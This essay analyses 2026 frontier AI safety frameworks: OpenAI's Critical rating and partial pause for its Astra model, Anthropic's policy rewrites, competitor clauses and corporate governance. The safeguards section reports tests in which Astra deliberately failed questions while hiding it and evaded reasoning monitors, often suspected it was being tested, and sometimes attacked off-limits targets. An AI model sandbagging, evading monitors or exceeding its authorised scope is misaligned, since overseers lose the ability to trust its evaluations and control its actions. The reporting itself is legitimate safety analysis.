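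### Did the pause meet the requirement?

According to Forlini, the framework committed OpenAI to pausing model development at the Critical threshold, but only some of the work stopped. Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

OpenAI says that Critical capability calls for stronger safeguards during development, and that it paused any work on Astra that lacked them until the work complied. This matches another passage in the framework, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while a Critical model is under development. But OpenAI didn't mention the instruction to halt in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September or 3 September.

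The two passages can be reconciled if OpenAI must first stop until it has specified a Critical standard, and may then continue under safeguards that meet it. Whether OpenAI complied then depends on when it specified the standard. It could argue that it had done so by 7 August, when it listed the new controls. If so, the halt could have lasted less than a day, because the instruction to stop requires OpenAI only to specify the standard, and the looser passage covers putting it into practice. But OpenAI later wrote that it had held back its larger runs while it "established higher bars" for safety and security, which suggests that the standard wasn't finished on 7 August. OpenAI hasn't published a dated Critical standard that would settle the question.

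It is also unclear when the duty to halt began. On 7 August OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had also decided that its safeguards were good enough. On a strict reading, the duty to halt began only then, when OpenAI had already met the condition for lifting it. A developer could use this reading to avoid ever halting, by not confirming a rating until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI didn't take full advantage of it, since it applied its strictest security rules to Astra from the first warning.

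The practical case for a partial pause is good, because a complete halt would have stopped the tests that established what Astra could do and the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI says it moved safety work to the more secure systems first. But this argument justifies an exception only for safety work, and OpenAI also allowed other Astra training that met its security rules. Its approach was a reasonable response to the danger, but it counts as a "halt" only if the standard already existed, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

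OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August.

### Confirming the rating

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. It published fuller evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the most realistic tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra widely used software and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke through a browser's defences after 29 hours, but the experts noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a well-defended operating system into full control.

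Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

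If OpenAI had wanted to avoid the rating, it could still have argued that Astra was a very strong High model. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts described attacks on one browser and one operating system. The security company Irregular ran its own tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In February, OpenAI had treated a lack of evidence about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex as a reason not to require a safeguard, but it gave Astra the higher rating despite the doubt.

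Outside critics have mostly objected to things other than the Critical rating. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, largely accepts the rating but finds several of OpenAI's claims about the model's good behaviour unjustified.

### Approving the safeguards

OpenAI confirmed the rating and announced that its safeguards were sufficient in the same post, then released the model two days later. Outsiders had known since 7 August that Astra might be Critical, but they had no chance to comment on the final safeguards before OpenAI approved them.

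The safeguards address two dangers, the first of which is a user who wants to attack someone. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also added filters and limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In one set of tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 percent.

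The second danger is that Astra might attack something without being asked. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can stop a task. But in its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to fail questions on purpose and hide it, a monitor that saw only its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all for Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also sees the model's actions, caught almost none of either model's deliberate failures on the same questions. Blatant misbehaviour was easier to spot. In a test where Astra was told to attack an off-limits system, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack.

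OpenAI relied mainly on evidence that Astra was unlikely to misbehave. In one test, Sol attacked off-limits systems in 55 percent of runs and Astra never did. Outside tests were less reassuring. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and found that its output often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, in up to about half of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour therefore weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult hacking exercises in a simulation that seemed to have internet access. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute couldn't tell how far Astra was acting on a belief that the targets were fake.

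The judgment that the safeguards were sufficient was therefore more debatable than the Critical rating, and it mattered more commercially because the release depended on it.

### Who took part, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI's leadership decided on the rating and the safeguards after its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and a board committee oversaw the process. Outside testers supplied evidence but didn't make these decisions. Besides Irregular, Apollo and the UK institute, they included the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the security company Gray Swan and four private red-teaming firms that OpenAI didn't name. Those four firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

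Outsiders can verify when OpenAI made its announcements and that it released Astra two days after confirming the rating. Anyone with access can test what the public version refuses. The makers of the affected software can confirm the new flaws OpenAI reports to them. The measurements of Astra's full hacking ability are harder to repeat, because the public version has restrictions that the tested versions lacked.

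Outsiders couldn't verify which training runs stopped, when the two weeks began or whether the restarted run met the new rules. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on the safeguards, partly because some details in the full report could help attackers. On 9 September, after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more fully that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't show that Astra will behave reliably elsewhere.

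### What the delay cost

OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't published a total. Forlini reports that experts estimated OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the July incident, a figure that doesn't include the cost of delaying Astra. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt some customers' legitimate work.

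A spokesperson said the release slipped by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). The spokesperson attributed the delay first to the pause after the July incident and then to extra time spent making sure the launch was safe. The threshold therefore explains only part of the delay.

OpenAI may have recovered some of what it lost by pausing. It sees AI for defending against hackers as a crucial source of revenue, and a Critical rating is evidence to those customers that the product is powerful. The pause may also have helped it keep staff. Several senior safety employees had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause.

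### How much the case proves

The Astra case is evidence that a developer may declare a threshold crossed even when it has a lot to lose. OpenAI did so with its most important new model while preparing for an expected public offering. Its main rival had just said that it didn't need to pause, and launched a new model on the day OpenAI confirmed the rating, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post. OpenAI also published findings about monitoring that made its safeguards look weaker. Publicity alone doesn't explain this well, because OpenAI could have advertised Astra's hacking skills without holding back its largest training run.

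But OpenAI also set the consequences of its declaration. It chose how long to pause, which work was exempt, what the new safeguards had to achieve and when to release the model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than set a fixed delay. Freedman expected market pressure to partly determine how long such efforts last.

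Letting a developer choose the length of its delay can help or harm the public. In the earlier invented example, a full delay costs the developer $400 million and prevents a disaster that would cost it $2 billion and society $40 billion. If a full delay is the only option, the developer declares a threshold crossed only when the chance of danger is above 20 percent. Suppose it can instead choose a shorter delay that costs $100 million and has a 50 percent chance of preventing the disaster.

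At a 15 percent chance of danger, the short delay saves the developer an average of

0.5 × 15% × $2 billion = $150 million,

which is more than it costs. The developer now declares, and the public gets some protection where it would have had none. At 25 percent, the full delay would leave the developer $100 million better off than releasing immediately, but the short delay would leave it $150 million better off. It chooses the short one, and society is left with an expected loss of $5 billion that the full delay would have prevented.

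To tell which of these Astra resembles, an outsider would need to know how long the safeguards needed and how long OpenAI would have waited under a fixed rule. OpenAI could have made the first question easier to answer by publishing its Critical standard before judging Astra against it.

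## Rewriting the framework when its requirements become costly

A developer that can't meet one of its own rules, or no longer wants to, can change the rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day the version takes effect, so the company can change a rule without advance public notice.

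A developer's power to amend its own framework limits how much the framework can bind it. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a public promise costs a developer $500 million in lost trust. The developer will keep a promise that costs $100 million to honour and rewrite one that costs $5 billion. A promise to stop development is among the most expensive a company can make, so it is also among the most likely to be rewritten. But developers need some power to amend, because in 2023 they were writing rules for models that nobody had built and were bound to get some wrong.

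### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It has since revised the policy eight times, most recently in July 2026. The table lists the main changes.

| Date | Less demanding | More demanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own triggers more testing, and no longer automatically requires stronger safeguards | New threshold for AI research |
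| March 2025 | Anthropic need not define tests for the next level by the time it builds models at the current one | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Security need not stop insiders with access to the weights | Nothing |
| February 2026 | No commitment to pause; protection against state-backed theft becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular risk reports, which also cover some unreleased models; published safety goals |
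| April to July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | The Trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers |

Anthropic's early revisions to its framework tightened some requirements and loosened others. Since February 2026, it has mostly added rules about what it discloses and who reviews it, while the biggest rules it removed were about what it must do when a model becomes dangerous.

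Anthropic opened its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) by describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language in February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones.

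One of those promises, to make a safety case for any model that could fully automate entry-level AI research, was close to taking effect. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. The new policy removes the threshold and only recommends a safety case, at a higher threshold. The timing looks bad, but Karnofsky had been arguing for a rewrite since February 2025, long before Claude Opus 4.6 existed.

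### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's official reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals. Karnofsky, who led it, gives several more reasons for the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Karnofsky thinks the old targets had become unachievable, which made them useless as motivation. When Anthropic was working towards its ASL-3 safeguards, staff worked urgently because the goal was difficult but reachable. The next level called for protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to running, where someone trying to beat their own best time over five kilometres will run faster than someone trying to beat the world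 record.

The prospect of a forced pause also put pressure on the company's risk assessments, as he described in the same essay. He doubts that a pause would have worked as a warning. Anthropic probably could not have proved that its models were dangerous, so he expected that pausing alone would make the company look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that a proposal to slow down is more credible from a company that is winning.

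Karnofsky hasn't ruled out a unilateral pause, but he objects to promising one years ahead, when nobody can specify the circumstances in which it would help. He also thought abandoning the promise just as it was about to bind would have set a worse example for other companies than a planned revision.

Anthropic's official view treats the race as a collective action problem, in which the companies would all be better off if everyone slowed down, but none wants to do it alone. Companies in that position can help one another by promising to slow down if the rest do. Karnofsky doubts that the race works like this, because he thinks some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, conditional promises will have little effect on those companies, and someone would have to compel them to slow down. Many people inside the industry seem closer to Anthropic's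 view, though employees don't set their companies' strategies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole field deliberately.

### A promise that people relied on

Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objected that the company had let people believe in it. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Odysseus.

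Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects evidence for this. When a sceptic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the sceptic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the policy set clear lines, not that they would never move.

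Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had benefited from the impression that its commitments were firm, using it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that many employees, Thomas included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that the policy had played some role in recruitment. But Thomas disputed the point about regulation, because the company had hoped that a working voluntary rule would be easier to turn into law.

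Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the misunderstanding. That doesn't help anyone who took a job there because of the pause commitment. Such harm is plausible, but nobody has shown how many people did so, or whether any government held back because of the commitment.

Critics also answered Anthropic's reasons. The old policy already contained an exception for competition. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic no longer has to wait for another developer to go first.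 The collective action argument is strong for a company that follows a careless rival past a threshold, but weaker for one that gets there first.

Williams and Freund accept the collective action argument but think it commits Anthropic to campaigning harder for regulation, since only regulation can bind everyone. They also think the company could have promised more by itself, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. This is a good reply to the complaint about unachievable targets, because a company can set an easier target and still agree to delay if it misses it. Anthropic set easier targets but attached no delay to them. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to be enough, but admits this is an open question.

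On balance, Williams and Freund prefer the rewrite to the alternatives. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they think a company is better off admitting that it won't honour a promise than leaving the promise in place. They worry most that other developers will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI added one to its framework in April 2025. Anthropic's clause, in an appendix to its 2026 policy, works in the opposite direction.

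| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | The framework's full safeguards apply | The strictest safeguards are only recommendations |
| What changes this | A rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals have contained the risk |
| What follows | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, within limits | Anthropic must delay until it has a strong case for safety, or until it matches its rivals |
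| If the evidence is unclear | The safeguards stay | No duty to delay |

The last row matters most because the evidence will usually be unclear. Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its duty to match careful rivals is also hard to trigger because every rival has to qualify. If each of five rivals independently had an 80 percent chance of providing strong evidence, all five would do so only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵).

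Anthropic is also unlikely to have a clear lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that frontier developers in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither duty to delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when competition is most likely to make companies cut corners. A weaker commitment might still apply. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

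OpenAI's clause can spread low standards from one developer to the next, as in the earlier example of ten developers who each follow a careless one. Anthropic's clause can only raise the company's safeguards, but it will rarely do so.

Karnofsky thinks the appendix will do little good or harm. He resisted a stricter version because Anthropic can't see its rivals' unreleased models, and so might have committed itself to a costly pause that nobody wanted. That is a real difficulty, and companies could reduce it by letting a third party verify what each of them is doing. It has also become more pressing, because the two duties to delay apply to models past the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic declared met in November 2026.

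### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Williams and Freund describe as a separate document for meeting its legal obligations. The company wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophes it considers most important, and to address laws such as California's SB 53 in the other document. OpenAI has made a similar split.

Keeping legal duties in a separate document from voluntary promises affects what happens when a company breaks or rewrites those promises. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 because they thought it had broken its Preparedness Framework. A company that separates the two can abandon a more ambitious voluntary promise without facing that accusation. But companies would probably promise less if every aspiration became a legal duty. How much weight a promise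 deserves therefore depends partly on which document contains it.

### Weaker pledges elsewhere

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, less than two weeks after its first warning about Astra. The company said the framework dated mostly from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had underestimated the capabilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face and so hadn't been monitoring it, which supported the company's explanation.

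Some of the changes that came with the announcement were stricter. OpenAI made continuous monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. So a company that rewrites its rules under pressure may still add to its own obligations. But OpenAI was revising the framework while deciding what the framework required of Astra, and the result would have been easier to trust if OpenAI had finished either task before starting the other.

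A panel of seven outside experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous capabilities. This is the broadest claim of retreat, and it comes from the July 2026 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI. The panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including the quality of their safety frameworks, using public material up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute published only the averages.

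Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI. Another member, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework. The panel's makeup is a reason for caution about the grades, which involve judgment, but less so about the pledges, which anyone can compare with earlier versions. The finding groups together changes of different sizes. OpenAI's clause leaves its safeguards in force by default, while Anthropic removed its pause commitment. Even so, the panel gave Anthropic the highest grades for both its safety framework (B−) and its overall performance (C+).

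### Slowing down without a rule

In the autumn, Anthropic was still facing criticism for its February decision. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned pause commitment. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement is consistent with the index, since the most careful of nine companies may still not be safe.

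Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not start the main training of its next model until January. The company had planned to start in November, and it wanted the extra six weeks or more to work on the model's alignment and on protecting its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether criticism contributed.

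The delay is evidence against the most cynical view of the February rewrite, that Anthropic gave up the duty to pause so that it would never have to slow down. It is also in tension with the company's argument that it couldn't commit to stopping while others carried on, since nine months later it slowed down alone. The two can be reconciled, because a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes legislation to slow it instead.

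The six-week delay may do little to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the group's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. The delay could still serve Anthropic's stated purpose. If the company uses the time to make its weights harder to steal, the public benefits even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

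Anthropic also adopted a small standing rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making AI more capable. Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. But in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates measure different outcomes, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, a rule that applies to every new frontier model can have more effect than a longer delay that happens once.

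A voluntary delay also gives outsiders little to rely on. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic decides how much its security must improve, and it can resume training in January even if it hasn't made that improvement.

The events of November fit both sides' expectations. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would be more honest about risk once it dropped the pause requirement. The company then declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, and a similar declaration under the old policy could have required a long pause. Critics had predicted that, without the rule, Anthropic would pass such a threshold and carry on, which it did with a delay of at least six weeks.

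### Telling learning from retreat

A company can publish the same amendment to its framework whether it has learned something or is backing out of a promise. Better procedures would make it easier to tell which is happening.

One safeguard is a notice period for any change that makes a rule less demanding, while stricter rules could take effect at once. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. A 90-day notice period would have required it to meet the old standard or postpone the release. The same notice would have caused little difficulty in February 2026, when the pause commitment was not yet about to constrain the company. According to Thomas, some employees had seen drafts close to the final policy at least three months earlier, but the public version took effect the day it was published.

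Karnofsky would object that rewriting the policy was already too slow. He spent a year on it and believes the old rules were distorting the company's work every day. A bad rule can do harm during a notice period, so a company might need a way to shorten the period, provided someone outside management agrees.

Stated reasons are most useful when outsiders can test them. In a useful explanation, the company would disclose whether it could have met the old rule and what evidence would lead it to restore that rule. Karnofsky's account of the February rewrite is unusually candid, but Anthropic's explanation of the May 2025 change is much weaker because it omitted both points. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing the framework the law covers, so the public may learn the reason after the new rule is in use.

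Outside consent would be a stronger check, because a company can always find reasons for a change it wants. Anthropic's board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before amending the policy. The company could require the Trust's agreement before loosening a rule, as it already does before choosing an external reviewer.

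## Safety officers, boards and other checks inside the company

A company can try to control a conflict of interest by assigning some of its own people to resist it. Frontier developers have appointed safety officers, advisory groups and board committees for this purpose, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. It is hard to tell from the titles of these people and bodies whether they could stop a release that management wants.

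### Six tests of an internal check

How well a safety officer, board or other internal body can check the company depends partly on who appoints it, who pays it, who can remove it and what information it sees. It also matters whether it can stop a release, and whether anyone outside the company finds out if it objects.

The rules for appointing, paying and removing people in these roles affect how much they risk by objecting. A safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss may still object, but doing so takes more courage than if only the board had that power. Independent pay doesn't remove all bias, since people lean towards the side they work for even when they earn a flat fee. Access also matters, because a body that sees only the final report can't tell which tests the staff left out. If nobody else hears about an objection, management can overrule it with few consequences. Arthur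 Andersen's internal standards group objected to Enron's accounting, but investors learned of this only after Enron collapsed.

| Check | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Who can remove it | What it sees | Can it stop a release? | Would outsiders learn of an objection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The full risk assessment | Yes, with the chief executive | Not necessarily |
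| Anthropic's board | The trust elects four of seven directors, the founders in effect three | Anthropic | Mostly whoever elected the director | Risk reports and staff comments, after the decision | Yes, by overruling management | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Trustees are meant to have no financial stake | Fellow trustees, who vote on yearly terms | The same papers as the board, plus briefings | Not directly, except through a vote on some risk reports | Perhaps, if it requests a public review |
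| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | No, it makes recommendations | Not necessarily |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | It belongs to a foundation with a large stake in OpenAI | The Foundation's board | Safety processes and leadership's decisions | Yes | Not necessarily |
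| Google DeepMind's internal councils | Google | Google | Google | Plans for models that set off an alert | Unclear | Not necessarily |
| Meta's senior reviewers | Meta | Meta | Meta | Test results and risk assessments | Yes, as part of management | Not necessarily |
| xAI's "risk owners" | xAI | xAI | xAI | The risks assigned to them | No known procedure | Not necessarily |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed the least. In February 2025 Google DeepMind named several councils that could review its response to a dangerous model, including an AGI Safety Council. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which of them, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta leaves the decision to senior leaders. At xAI the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the release decision.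 xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so it may have arrangements it hasn't made public.

### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its experts assess the risks and write a draft, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send the report, their decision and the staff's comments to the board and the trust only after they have decided.

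Sending directors the staff's comments is a strength of this procedure, because it shows them what people inside the company doubted. But directors who disagree have to reverse a decision management has already made, which is harder than withholding consent. They would be challenging the chief executive, possibly after customers and staff have started making plans.

The board and the trust need to approve a report only when marginal risk, the comparison with other developers' models, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. It is sensible to require consent in that case, but Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who judges whether the role is "major". The chief executive and the officer approve the text, so they have much influence over how prominent the comparison is. If they based the decision mainly on Anthropic's own safeguards and mentioned rivals only in support, they could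 argue that they didn't need consent from the board and the trust.

The trust's approval vote can also come months after customers begin using a model. Anthropic doesn't tie its risk reports to releases, and a report covers models already on the market. When the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis, but it wrote the approval steps for the regular reports.

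The Responsible Scaling Officer is involved earlier, because the officer approves development and deployment decisions. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation, reviews major contracts for consistency with it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. One employee therefore helps write and apply the rules and hears complaints about how they were applied. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders of Anthropic. A co-founder knows the models well and is hard to pressure, but also has an unusually large financial interest in what the officer decides.

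### What the trust gained in April 2026

On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. It also made regular briefings for the trustees a formal requirement. The briefings now cover training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

The trust still can't ordinarily veto a release. Its new powers mainly help it check management's account, which it would struggle to do alone. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not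 an AI safety body. People with these backgrounds may ask very good questions about a safety argument, but they would need help to check whether staff had tested a model hard enough.

Company briefings don't fully provide that help, because management chooses what to emphasise. An outside review does, if the trustees know when to ask for one. They may request it privately, which could make it franker, or publicly, which would make the result harder for management to ignore.

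### When staff think the company has broken its rules

Employees often know about a problem before directors do. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly and to protect people from retaliation. In February 2026 it also introduced a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help employees who are unsure.

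The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company didn't substantiate. Otherwise, the people investigating could dismiss an awkward complaint without any director hearing of it. If the company substantiates a breach and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

At Anthropic, a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The company's main policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision and is also a director. It doesn't name the trust as a recipient either. Sending complaints about the chief executive to the trustees would be a small change, and the trustees have less to lose from an unwelcome finding.

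Legal agreements can discourage people from speaking out. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel shares already earned by anyone who refused. OpenAI apologised and released them from the agreements. Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

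California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and bans retaliation, though its main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may have to rely on other laws or on the company's promise not to retaliate.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic published details of its ownership on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a body of "financially disinterested" people who help keep that balance.

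The trust holds one special share, which carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. In 2023 it could choose only one of five directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 percent. The founders' share disappears once that company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share follows the public shareholders' vote.

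On a board of seven, this gives the trust four seats and the founders three. But the trust doesn't fully control one of its four seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. When the trust picks the director for that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. If the employees side with the committee, the trust has chosen only three directors, and the three elected by the founders would need just one more vote to win. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

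*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board's rules shortly before the share sale. One of the trust's seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the chief executive could break a tie. If that rule still applies, an empty trust seat helps the chief executive as much as a friendly director would. The trust can avoid this by filling its seats quickly.

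An older essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised a more basic worry, that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under terms Anthropic hadn't published. The company's charter now eases that worry somewhat, because loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent. However, the agreement that governs the trust wasn't public when loops wrote, and it could contain another way to dissolve the trust.

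Anthropic's share structure protects cautious decisions from one source of commercial pressure. If the company delays a profitable model, public shareholders can't vote out the directors, and the company's legal form makes it harder for shareholders to sue. An ordinary company's board would have much less freedom to delay.

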